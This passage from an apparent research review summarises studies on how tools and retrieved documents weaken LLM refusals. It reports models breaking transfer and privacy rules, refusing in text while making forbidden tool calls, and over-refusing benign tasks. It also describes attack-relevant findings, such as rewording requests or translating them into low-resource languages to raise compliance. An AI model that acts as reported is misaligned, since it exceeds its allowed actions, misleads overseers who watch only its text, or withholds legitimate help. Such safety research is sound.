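GPT-OSS-20b, the only model in both studies, lost 40.2 points here and 20.4 in the Leuven study, where the request stayed the same. The studies differ in other ways, but rewording may well account for some of the gap. Another model judged the paired prompts equivalent in meaning, but the results by type of harm suggest that the harm is often harder to notice in the reworded version. Models complied with more than half of the reworded requests in categories such as fraud and discrimination, while refusals stayed high for hate speech, where the harm is in the words themselves.

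Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) make the strongest causal claim, in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They asked Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B to make bank transfers under a rule that capped each transfer at $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums. When the models had a transfer tool and the request described the transfer as an internal adjustment, violation rates reached 85% for Llama and 76% for Mistral.

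The abstract contrasts this with perfect compliance in text, but in the paper's own results Mistral gave advice that broke the rules in up to 18% of text-only cases. More importantly, a model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer, so the rise in forbidden transfers from 0% to 85% partly reflects the study's design. Llama did go from giving no rule-breaking advice to attempting many rule-breaking transfers, which is a real and worrying difference. But the study has no condition in which the tool is visible and the prompt asks for prose, so it can't separate the effect of seeing a tool from the effect of being able to use one.

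### Does the model still register the harm?

Perhaps the schemas crowd out the signs that a request is harmful. To test this, Rodríguez and colleagues examined the models' activations, the thousands of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. They averaged the activations over harmful requests, did the same for benign ones, and subtracted:

harm direction = average for harmful requests − average for benign requests

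This is a linear direction, a fixed pattern of changes across the model's activations. One can scale the pattern to a length of 1, multiply each activation of a new request by the matching number in the pattern, and add up the results. The sum is a harm reading, which is higher when the request looks more like the harmful examples.

AUROC measures how well such readings separate two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen benign one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Directions taken from conversation scored between 0.81 and 0.95 on conversational prompts, and between 0.76 and 0.91 on tool prompts. The readings separated harmful from benign requests somewhat less well on tool prompts, but still well above chance.

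The team then compared refusals at similar harm readings. With tools, models rarely refused requests below a certain reading and usually refused those above it. In conversation, they often refused requests across nearly the whole range. The threshold, which the team defines as the reading at which a model refuses half the time, was higher with tools in all eight models.

Attaching tools may raise the level of perceived harm at which a model refuses, even though the model still represents the request as harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is a harm reading of 2 in conversation and 6 with tools. The model would then refuse a request with a reading of 4 only in conversation, and one with a reading of 8 in both settings. The data roughly fit this pattern. Refusal rates differed between the settings by 43 to 98 percentage points among the third of harmful requests with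 the lowest readings, and by less among the third with the highest.

### Is the threshold the cause?

The threshold describes the pattern well but doesn't establish its cause. A good AUROC means that researchers can extract information about harm from the activations, but the model may or may not use that information when deciding whether to refuse. Equal readings also may not mean equal perceived harm in the two settings, because the harm directions from conversation and from tool use had cosine similarities of only 0.22 to 0.71, where 1 would mean identical directions.

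Rodríguez and colleagues ran one causal test, disabling the neurons that contributed most to the harm reading in one setting. In seven of the eight models, this lowered the reading in that setting more than disabling the neurons that contributed most in the other setting. The harm reading therefore comes partly from different neurons in the two settings. But the test didn't measure refusals, so it can't explain why they fall.

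Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They gave five open models harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, both in conversation and with tools. Of the requests that a model refused in conversation, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call when tools were attached. In runs with unsafe calls, the team then replaced one internal signal with its value from the matching conversation.

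This prevented only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models, which suggests that a weakened signal isn't the whole problem. It prevented 90% in Gemma-3-27B, but that model had made few unsafe calls. In most of the prevented cases, the model made no call at all, and at least 80% of the remaining calls were unsafe. So the signal has some influence on whether a model makes a call, but very little on how safe the call is.

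Gupta and colleagues call this signal a refusal direction, but they compute it from harmful and benign requests, much as the Leuven team computes its harm direction. Gupta's team found the signal weaker with tools in four of the five models. The Leuven team also measured lower values along its harm direction with tools for most requests, but activations had moved just as far along random directions. The weakening may therefore be part of a general response to a different kind of prompt and not specific to harm.

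The two studies favour the idea that tools mainly change what the model does with the harm signal, but the evidence is incomplete. Gupta and colleagues restored one signal at one layer, and refusal may depend on several. Their tool prompts also named specific tools, so the results don't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the wording.

### Declining in text while making the call

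A model can refuse a request in text and still attempt it through a tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) built a benchmark to measure this mismatch in *Mind the GAP*. In February 2026, they tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 in six regulated domains: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each domain had its own simulated tools and a list of forbidden calls, such as a query for patient records. A run counts as a GAP case if the model attempts a forbidden call but refuses in its final text and reveals no personal data there.

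With a neutral system prompt, GAP cases made up 2% of runs with harmful requests for Claude and 21% for GPT-5.2. Instructions to verify authorization and protect personal data raised the share of runs with no forbidden call from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% for Claude. Even so, 219 GAP cases remained across all six models, about 5% of the runs under those instructions. GPT-5.2 did worst when the system prompt encouraged tool use. It attempted a forbidden call in 211 (79%) of the 266 runs where it refused in text, while the corresponding share for Claude was 7.2%.

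*When Saying "No" Is Not Enough* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) also reports models refusing in text while taking the harmful action. In tests by Nawal and colleagues, written refusals accompanied 33.6% of the harmful tool calls. An operator who monitors only the text would count all of these cases as successful refusals.

But Cartagena and Teixeira's benchmark has no condition without tools, so it can't show that tools caused the forbidden calls. Five of its seven harmful scenarios in each domain also use techniques for getting around safeguards, so its rates are a poor guide to everyday use. And some GAP cases are less alarming than they sound, because a model may run a query and then decline to share the result because it is sensitive. The query is still a violation if the model wasn't authorized to make it, but it does less damage than a leak.

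Much of Claude's advantage in score came from using tools less. Under the neutral prompt, it made no tool call in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Using tools less is safe but could inconvenience someone with a legitimate request.

The GAP benchmark gives little reason to expect that letting a model think first would make it refuse as often with tools as without them. The Leuven team left this largely untested because it switched off the models' reasoning modes where it could. In one GAP run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it faced an attempt at manipulation, and listed reasons to follow security practice. It then decided to leave the matter to the tools' access controls and requested four passwords and keys, though a guard blocked the calls. A rough keyword search classed 87% of Claude's unsafe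 runs as cases where it acknowledged a risk and then acted anyway. Written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of how a model reached its decision, but in these cases the model had at least produced the relevant warning.

### Where in training does it come from?

Nobody has established why models refuse less when a tool is attached. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that safety training mostly rewards refusals in text, and that models choose tool calls through a partly separate process that this training affects less. That would explain why the same reply can contain both a refusal and a forbidden tool call.

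Nawal and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, with no tool calls in the training examples, and then tested them with the web-page reader. In the three cases where the model could still use the tool for benign requests, harmful calls became rarer but didn't disappear. This suggests that text refusals and tool calls aren't completely separate, since training on text alone affected the calls. The team tried only one training recipe with a single random seed, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

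Rodríguez and colleagues say they can't tell from their results what causes the drop in refusals. It could be the original training on text, later safety training, training in tool use, or some combination. To find out, researchers would need to run the same tests on versions of one model saved at different stages of training.

### Are some of the lost refusals a good thing?

Some of the refusals that disappear when tools are attached were probably unnecessary. Models can refuse too much, and conversational tests of action requests seem to encourage this. Counted the same way as the refusal rates above, the eight Leuven models refused between 23% and 61% of AgentHarm's benign tasks in conversation. GPT-OSS-20b refused the most, usually citing harm. If tools make a model more willing to do harmless work, that is an improvement, but the same change could also make it accept some borderline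 requests. Consistent with this, the largest differences were among the harmful requests with the lowest harm readings, although a low reading is the model's assessment and doesn't make a request acceptable.

A tool can also be a legitimate reason to comply. When a company connects a model to its customer database, it implies that at least some queries are allowed. In four of the six domains in the GAP benchmark, any call to a data-access tool counts as forbidden, although a model could reasonably rely on a real database to check permissions. Compliance matters less if such checks exist. Cartagena and Teixeira found that blocking forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 points under the neutral prompt, even though the models attempted those calls about as often.

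It would be a mistake to explain away the whole drop like this, however. Nothing about an email tool makes it acceptable to arrange a drug handover. Models with tools also still distinguish between harmful and benign requests, just not sharply enough. In the tests by Nawal and colleagues, the seven models opened a web page for 95% to 100% of requests to summarize it, and for 8% to 90% of harmful requests involving the same page. (Whether they then refuse after reading it is a question about retrieval, which comes next.)

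The results of the Leuven team's privacy test are the hardest to justify. The test used 250 scenarios in which a user asked the model to send someone's private information to another person. The system prompt was the same with and without the tool, and it prohibited such disclosures to unauthorized recipients. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.6% of the requests in conversation and 0.4% with a tool. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate fell from 86.4% to zero. The drop was much smaller for Gemma-4-12B, from 56.4% to 48.4%, and GPT-OSS-20b's drop of 4.4 points could be chance. Since the prohibition was in the context window each time, the first two models had no good reason to treat the tool as permission.

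## How does retrieved text change a model's answers?

Retrieved text can change a model's answers once it is in the context window, whereas tool schemas can change its behaviour before any tool has run. The text can supply information that the weights lack or contradict information they contain. It can also lead the model to give a similar but wrong answer, or to answer a question it should decline, either because the necessary information is missing or because the request is harmful.

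### Supplying facts, and noticing when they are missing

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built a test from the wiki of the video game Minecraft. A language model wrote 700 questions that the wiki could answer on 31 March 2025 and 300 that only pages created later could answer, such as how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The search covered only the old pages, so a model trained before the later pages were created should abstain on those 300 questions by saying that it lacks the answer.

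The team tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. These are the averages over the resulting 40 configurations.

| Retrieval | Accuracy, answerable questions | Correct abstention, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 17.1% |
| Five passages, one search | 68.5% | 56.4% |
| Up to two more searches if the model asks | 69.3% | 46.4% |

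Adding five retrieved passages nearly tripled accuracy. It also made abstention much more common, with a significant rise in 38 of the 40 configurations. Without retrieval, Llama 3.3 70B made up a figure of 8 armour points for copper armour (the real figure is 4). With retrieval, it abstained. Perhaps a page that lists leather, iron, gold and diamond armour but not copper makes the missing information easier to detect.

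Further searching undid part of this gain and barely improved accuracy. For example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after more searching it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes. The team can't tell which part of the procedure caused this, because extra searches also add text. The prompt may also have contributed, since the model was asked whether the passages were enough to answer from, but not whether it should answer at all.

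The scoring rule behind these abstention figures is stricter than one might expect. Qwen3 32B said that copper horse armour "is not a recognized item in the game" and that it therefore gives 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial and count it as a failure, because an old wiki can't show that something doesn't exist today. That is a little harsh, since nobody told the models the game might have changed. But the effects of retrieval remain when premise denials are counted as abstentions.

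Bigger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with abstention. Trust-Align 3B, a model trained specifically to abstain, abstained correctly on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the model it was built on, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. All these results come from a single well-kept wiki, and they could easily differ for a company's archive of half-updated documents.

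### Is the text enough to answer from?

A wrong answer can come from bad retrieval or from a model misusing good retrieval. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by defining a context as sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

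The definition doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer, so software can apply it while a system is running. Gemini 1.5 Pro classified 93% of 115 hand-labelled examples correctly. The drawback is that a passage containing a false answer also counts as sufficient.

When the context was insufficient, the stronger models of 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5) often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. This fits the Minecraft results, where retrieval improved abstention but about 44% of the unanswerable questions still got a denial or an unsupported answer.

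However, leading models also gave correct answers 35% to 62% of the time with insufficient context, so a system that declined whenever the text was insufficient would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with a measure of the model's confidence to decide when to abstain, which raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10%. Google has since added a sufficiency check to a commercial product. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* claims up to 34% higher accuracy than standard RAG, but this is the company's own figure for the whole product, of which the check is only one part.

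A model can answer wrongly even when the retrieved text contains the answer. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) gave eleven models 445 harmless questions, each with five Wikipedia paragraphs that contained the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy, at 77.8%, and Gemma-7B had the lowest, at 42.5%.

### When the text contradicts the model

Researchers call a contradiction in what a model has learned or retrieved a knowledge conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists three kinds. Retrieved text may contradict what the model learned in training, retrieved passages may contradict each other, or the model's own knowledge may be inconsistent, so that it answers differently when a user rephrases the question.

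Estimates of how often a model follows the text it is given rather than what it learned in training vary widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) collects several. In a 2021 experiment that swapped one name in a passage for another, models gave the answer they had learned 47% of the time. In a 2024 experiment with fluent passages written to support a different answer, models followed the text 96% of the time. In a 2022 experiment with 50 to 100 passages per question, models gave memorised answers less than 3.6% of the time. The experiments used different models as well as different passages, but models seem to follow text more readily when it is well written and there is a lot of it.

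That is what an operator wants if the text is right, but wrong text can make even a fairly recent model much less accurate. The same paper cites a test in which plausible false text cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7% on tasks it could do from its own knowledge.

The kind of fact also affects whether retrieved text changes a model's answer. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the most consistent sign that text won't change the answer is that the fact is changeable, either because it varies over time or because people dispute it. This is inconvenient because facts that change over time are among the main reasons for using retrieval. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) finds that models tend to draw on what they learned in the language of the question, and that this affects which of two conflicting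 sources they favour.

### Distraction

A retrieved passage can mislead a model without contradicting anything. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) studies passages that are close to the question in meaning but irrelevant to its answer, and notes that different passages may mislead different models. Search engines tend to return such passages because they rank by similarity. Text on an unrelated subject is often less of a problem, and *MUDDLE* (2026) cites earlier work in which some off-topic documents even helped.

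In the Minecraft test, each question came with a short scenario, such as a player riding across the plains. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the search returned at least one passage that had been used to write the scenario. Such passages were related to the scene but didn't help answer the question. When the team removed the scenarios, all ten models correctly declined to answer more often.

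Retrieved passages that lack the answer do little harm if enough good ones remain. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave small models five supporting passages, then replaced two of them with highly ranked passages that lacked the answer. Among the questions the models answered, exact matches with the reference answer fell from 56.9% to 54.9%. In a harder condition, one passage gave a plausible false answer and the other four gave no answer. Instructing the models to abstain did not work in that condition.

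### Unsafe answers from safe documents

An and colleagues tested whether models are safer when they answer from vetted documents, using 5,592 harmful questions and the same eleven models. For each question, they used a keyword search to fetch five paragraphs from English Wikipedia and instructed the model to answer only from them. A separate model, Llama Guard 2, classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

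Eight of the eleven models gave unsafe answers clearly more often with the paragraphs than without them. The team also labelled each set of five paragraphs as unsafe if at least one contained harmful information that answered the question. By this standard, 94.7% of the sets were safe. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for seven of the models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
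|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Unsafe documents look like the obvious culprit, because unsafe answers are far more common with them. But they are rare. For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate is

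0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.48% + 1.67% ≈ 9.2%

The first term, from the safe sets, makes up 81.8% of the total. If an operator had removed every unsafe document and the affected questions had then behaved like the rest, the rate would have fallen only from 9.2% to 7.9%, still more than 20 times the rate without retrieval. The 31.5% may also overstate the effect of unsafe documents, since most of the sets containing them concerned malware, and Llama-3-8B was already relatively weak on malware questions without any documents.

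An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed safe documents and found two patterns. Sometimes the model repurposed the text, as when one model was given a document on why people deny climate change and how to respond, and wrote a misleading speech in favour of denial. In other cases the model added harmful material from its own weights, although the prompt told it to use only the documents. They suspect that safety training doesn't carry over well to summarising sources, and that a relevant document makes the topic look acceptable, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

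Three models hardly changed overall, for different reasons. Zephyr was already so unsafe that adding retrieval made little difference. Gemma-7B looked safe because it was bad at using documents. It refused 22.2% of the harmless questions described above, often on the grounds that the paragraphs didn't contain the answer when they did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the eleven models on the harmless questions, so poor reading can't explain its low rates. Its result shows that a model can use documents well without becoming much less safe.

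One weakness of the comparison is that the instructions changed along with the documents. Also allowing the models to use their own knowledge made almost no difference, but both versions of the instructions still asked for an answer based on sources. Another weakness is that the models are from 2023 and 2024.

Retrieval did make some attacks less effective. The team used an automatic search to find strings of text that made Llama-3-8B comply with requests it had refused. Most strings found without documents stopped working when the documents were present. Strings optimised with the documents present worked better, but were less effective when adding the string changed which paragraphs were retrieved.

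### From Wikipedia to the open web

If retrieved documents weaken a model's refusals, a wider choice of documents might weaken them further. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared models with no retrieval, with access to Wikipedia, and with access to the open web. They tested GPT-4o-mini and four small open models on two sets of prompts about bias and two about other harms.

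Retrieval improved Llama 3.2's answers to questions about Wikipedia articles from 2.15 to 2.95 on a five-point scale, and its answers to web questions from 3.30 to as much as 3.68. Access to Wikipedia also lowered the refusal rate in all 20 combinations of model and prompt set, from an average of 87% to 66% across the paper's figures.

Going from Wikipedia to the web had a much smaller effect. With the same agent software, the average fell only to 63%, and refusals became rarer in 12 combinations, more common in 7 and unchanged in one. The paper's claim that wider access consistently reduces refusals therefore holds for the first step but is too strong for the second.

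The paper's conclusion that safety prompts fail is also a bit too pessimistic. Instructions to consider ethical problems before searching and to check the answer afterwards raised the Wikipedia average from 66% to 75%, recovering over 40% of the loss.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of retrieved text destabilises safety, partly because most of Llama 3.2's drop in safety appeared with just one document. But the models with retrieval also had a search tool and instructions for using it, and exposure to tools can lower refusals by itself, so the study can't show how much of the drop the documents caused.

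The models' answers also became more biased with retrieval. On a five-point scale where low scores mean more stereotyped answers, the average fell from 4.1 to 3.1 when the models retrieved text from Wikipedia, and every model's score fell on both bias sets. Removing biased documents may not solve this, as *No Free Lunch* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that RAG still led to biased outputs when the document collection had been fully screened for bias.

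### The same page, pasted or fetched

To separate the effect of the documents from that of the tool, researchers need to deliver the same text in different ways. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) did this with a test framework called AgentREVEAL, which pairs 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages on related subjects. The study tested eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

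| How the page reaches the model | Mean harm score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| The harness pastes the page into the prompt | 2.47 |
| The model fetches the page in response to the harmful request | 2.66 |
| The model fetches the page first, and the harmful request follows | 2.44 |

Most of the increase in score comes from the text. Pasting in the page without a tool raised the score by 0.67 points, and fetching it with a tool added another 0.19. The tool's added increase is less reliable, since it appeared in only five of the eight models. One of the exceptions, Llama-3.1-8B, produced only the tool call in 47% of its runs, which probably lowered its score.

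Separating the fetch from the harmful request brought the score back to about the level of a pasted page. Nawal and colleagues attribute this to what they call commitment bias, where a model that has already fetched a page for a harmful request is less likely to refuse that request afterwards. The extra turn of conversation alone didn't fully explain the improvement, since adding a harmless, unrelated turn produced only about 35% of it. When they kept the number of turns but put the fetch and the harmful request back together, harm rose again.

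An operator could apply this by having the harness fetch a linked page in a separate step, before the model receives the rest of the request. In the team's tests, separating the steps did not reduce accuracy on trivia questions. Separating the steps is a partial remedy at best, because 2.44 is still well above 1.80, and DeepSeek-V3 became more harmful.

### How a warning can raise compliance

The team also grouped the pages by their stance on the harmful act. Scores were highest, averaging 2.91, when the model fetched pages that helped with the act. They still averaged 2.25 when it fetched pages containing warnings or arguments against the act, compared with 1.80 when it fetched no page. The researchers call this increase from opposing pages the Safe Source Paradox. It appeared in seven of the eight models and was statistically reliable in five.

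In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a threatening message, but complied fully after it fetched a page for fire wardens that covered only evacuation and incident reporting.

The proposed explanation is that a page on a subject activates information about it already stored in the model, including harmful information, regardless of the page's tone. Three observations support this. The answers often included harmful details that were not on the page. When the team masked subject-specific words but kept the page's disapproving tone, the models went back to refusing. When the team substituted pages on unrelated subjects, the average score fell to 1.72, slightly below the score with no page.

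Relevance also affects commitment bias. When the pages were unrelated to the harmful request, the gap between fetching them during the request and fetching them before it shrank from 0.22 to 0.12 points. Both effects depend on relevance, perhaps because a model that has just fetched a useful page has both the material for an answer and a half-finished task. An operator can't remove relevance, because the purpose of retrieval is to find relevant text.

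The result for unrelated pages is evidence against the idea that any retrieved text will weaken refusals, but it is less conclusive than it looks. A model that must answer from an unrelated page may say that the page doesn't help, and the score would count that as safe. Gemma-7B similarly looked safe in the Wikipedia test because it read poorly. The masking result is better evidence because the models actually refused in that test.

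The paradox also appeared in all six closed models tested. The effect was only 0.07 to 0.09 points in GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but 0.61 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. It is therefore a serious concern for small open models and some commercial ones, but a minor one for models that already refuse nearly all harmful requests.

Filtering retrieved pages is not a promising defence if harmless pages cause much of the trouble. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 39.4% of the pages that directly helped with a harmful act, and 18.8% of the pages that opposed the act. When it judged each page together with the harmful request, it flagged 86.1% of the pairs and none of 488 harmless pairs. But most of that success came from reading the request, since it flagged only 35.0% when the same pages came with a neutral request for a summary.

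### The decision to fetch

A model can avoid these effects by not fetching the page. In the web-reader tests of seven small open models described earlier, Nawal and colleagues also scored the answers that followed a fetch. On average, 74.5% were harmful, ranging from 51.1% to 100% across the models. The pages were the most helpful ones available for each harmful act, so these figures are close to a worst case. They also exclude requests for which the model did not fetch a page.

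To find out what the decision depends on, the team split 147 of the requests into a topic, an action and a detail such as "step by step", and made each part neutral in turn. Changing the action altered the fetch rate by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the detail. Six of the seven models, all but Mistral-7B, respond more to what the user wants to do than to the subject. This is reasonable, since a chemistry student and a poisoner may ask about the same substance.

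Supplying a web address may make models unusually likely to fetch a page. When no address was supplied, six of the seven models still made one up and called the tool for 16% to 58% of the harmful requests. Safety warnings in both the system prompt and the tool description helped somewhat, but models still fetched the page for 6% to 72% of harmful requests.

These tests were in English. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), the same researchers, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, translated the requests into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole and kept the page in English. Across ten models, the average fetch rate for harmful requests rose from 46.9% in English to 67.4% in the other languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the page for 21.3% of the requests in English, 23.6% in Chinese and 77.4% in Igbo.

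In the four closed models, the fetch rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, while the rate for harmless requests stayed near 95% in both languages. Bad translations don't explain much of the change. Across the ten models, the average increase was 27.5 points for the full set and 23.3 points when the team kept only the Igbo requests that passed its strictest check of meaning.

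After the fetch, the results depended on the model. In the closed models, the share of harmful answers rose from 46.5% in English to 67.2% in Chinese and Hindi, and 60.7% in the other four languages. Translating only the page made no consistent difference, but requiring the answer in the page's language raised the share in the closed models from 50.3% to 57.4%, with most of the increase in Chinese and Hindi.

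In the four smallest models, by contrast, the share of harmful answers after a fetch fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in the four languages with less text on the web. The drop occurred mainly on requests that the models had failed to understand, so it mostly does not reflect an improvement. In a related check of harmless answers that these models gave when they had to reply in Chinese or Hindi, only 40.0% were real refusals, and in 51.5% the model cited language difficulties or produced something unusable.

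## What changes when input comes from a camera or microphone?

When a model receives a picture from a phone camera, the lens, the light and the phone's software all affect the numbers it processes. Two pictures of the same scene can therefore give the same model different numbers, and sometimes lead to different answers. Text from a retrieved web page, by contrast, reaches the model roughly as its author wrote it. Connecting an image or sound encoder to a language model can also change which requests the model refuses, even when the picture is clear.

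### From scene to answer

Suppose someone photographs a water bottle on a desk and asks a model what it is. The picture goes through these stages.

| Stage | What it does | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Lens | Focuses light from the scene | Sharpness, distortion, and how much of the frame the bottle fills |
| Exposure | Sets how much light enters and how strongly the camera amplifies the signal | Brightness, motion blur and noise |
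| Sensor | Turns light into numbers | Noise in dark areas, and lost detail where the light is too bright to measure |
| Image signal processor | Turns the raw numbers into a normal-looking picture | Colour, contrast and fine texture |
| Compression | Makes the file smaller | Fine detail and clean edges |
| Resizing | Fits the picture to the model's input size | Small objects and small text |
| Encoder | Turns pixels into vectors, which are lists of numbers | Which features of the picture remain available |
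| Language model | Produces an answer from the vectors and the question | How much the picture counts against the words |

Exposure depends on how long the shutter stays open, how wide the aperture is, and the ISO, which controls amplification. Different combinations can produce the same brightness with different side effects. A slow shutter blurs moving objects, for example, and a high ISO adds noise.

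The image signal processor usually corrects colour and lens distortion, reduces noise, and works out a full colour for each pixel (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2020, *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*). Many phone makers buy these processors from other companies, so two phones with similar cameras can produce quite different pictures. Even phones of the same model reportedly sometimes contain different processors.

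Some of the changes along the way destroy information. Let X be the scene, H everything the camera does to it, N the noise and Y the resulting picture:

Y = H(X) + N

If two different scenes produce the same signal in the camera, no later processing can determine from the recorded data which scene was there. Two distant number plates that differ in one character might produce the same few grey pixels. A program that sharpens the picture may still produce a readable plate, but that character is a guess based on the plates in its training data. Qiu (2026) makes this argument about image restoration in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* and suggests varying the program's assumptions or random seed as a check. A detail that changes with the seed probably came from the program and not from the scene.

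Other changes preserve the information but put it in a form that was rare in the model's training data. These are much easier to fix, because a correction can return the picture to a more common form.

The path from a microphone is similar. The microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, a converter measures that voltage thousands of times a second, software compresses the result, and an encoder turns it into vectors. Pitchai Muthu, whose white paper on industrial devices came up earlier, gives three examples of what can go wrong, without measurements. Audio compression can clip the loudest peaks, which loses detail as overexposure does in a photo of the sky. Data can arrive with irregular timing, and software can make unrequested changes to the format of the samples.

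### One picture, five phones

Cameras are better studied. Cidon and colleagues fixed five phones to a mount in a dark room, facing a computer screen, and had all of them photograph the same pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks from five angles. They then ran one image classifier, MobileNetV2, on the photos, always with the same weights. (A classifier picks a label from a fixed list.)

The classifier's accuracy was between 59% and 64% on every phone, but for 14% to 17% of the pictures, it was right with at least one phone and wrong with at least one other. The team calls this share "instability."

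Accuracy can hide instability because answers that become wrong are offset by others that become right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two phones photograph the same 100 objects. The classifier recognises 52 of them from both phones, 8 only from phone A, 8 only from phone B, and 32 from neither. Its accuracy is 60% on each phone, but switching from A to B would make 8 right answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right.

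The 14% to 17% comes from comparing five phones at once. Each extra phone adds another chance of disagreement, so the figure for any two of them would be lower. Photos from the same phone can also get different labels, though this was much rarer than disagreement between phones. For example, a Samsung Galaxy S10 took two photos of a water bottle a second apart, with nobody touching it, and the classifier labelled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle".

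For most of the unstable pictures, the classifier's confidence was low whether it was right or wrong, so a tiny difference in the pixels could change its answer. In a smaller, more worrying group, its confidence was very high for one phone's photo and low for another's.

To find the causes, the team varied one part of the path at a time.

| What varied | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality, three levels | 54.0% to 54.5% | 7.6% |
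| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF) | 53.9% to 55.2% | 9.7% |
| Image processing (ImageMagick or Photoshop) | 54.8% and 50.0% | 14.1% |
| Processor and operating system | Not given | 0.6% |

For the last row, five other phones classified identical picture files. The small disagreement came from the way two of them decoded JPEG files, and it disappeared when the team used PNG files instead.

Cidon and colleagues conclude that image processing and compression explain most of the instability. The table seems to support this, but one of their experiments makes it doubtful. They had the iPhone and the Samsung save raw photos and converted both sets with the same program, which should have removed most differences in processing and compression. Instability between the two phones fell by only 11.5% on average. The team suspects that the phones had already done some processing on the "raw" photos,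 which may be right, but the lenses, the sensors and the phones' slightly different positions could also account for the remaining instability. The 14.1% may also be too high, since Photoshop and ImageMagick stood in for the phones' own processors and may differ from each other more than those processors do.

The team also trained the classifier to be more stable by showing it pairs of pictures, an original and an altered version, and penalising it for responding to them differently. Instability between the Samsung and the iPhone fell to 3.9% when the altered version was a real iPhone photo of the same object. It fell to 4.2% with only ten iPhone photos per type of object, and to 4.5% with random changes to colour, contrast and compression, which required no new photos.

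The paper describes this as a reduction of about 75%, which overstates the effect of the pairs. Ordinary fine-tuning on Samsung photos, without any pairs, had already brought instability down to about 7%, and the pairs removed between a third and a half of what remained.

MobileNetV2 is a small classifier built for phones, and it was already getting about 40% of the pictures wrong. Larger models may well be more stable, as some later results suggest.

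### Restoring the contrast

The differences between formats in the phone study were mostly invisible to the eye, but a cheap camera can degrade images more visibly. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (Mali, 2026) describes a zebra-crossing detector that runs on a small chip next to the camera. The network was trained on photographs that use the full range from black to white, but this camera's pictures have only a narrow range of greys.

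Mali reduced the contrast of the test pictures to match the camera's. The crossing detector's accuracy fell from 79.4% to 47.7% on 524 dashcam frames and from 79.1% to 67.0% on 115 street photographs. Always answering "crossing" would have scored 55.7% on the dashcam frames, because 292 of them contain one.

The remedy is a simple contrast adjustment before the picture reaches the network. It finds the 25th darkest and the 25th brightest of the picture's 4,800 pixels, then stretches the greys between them towards the full range. If those two pixels have values of 90 and 190 on a scale from 0 to 255, the differences between those greys grow by a factor of 2.55. Skipping the most extreme pixels prevents a single lamp from distorting the calculation. The factor can't exceed 2.7, because more stretching would turn faint texture on a flat surface into stripes that could mislead a crossing detector.

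With this step, accuracy on the flattened pictures rose to 78.2% and 78.3%, within about a point of the original scores, so the pictures still contained nearly all the information the network needed.

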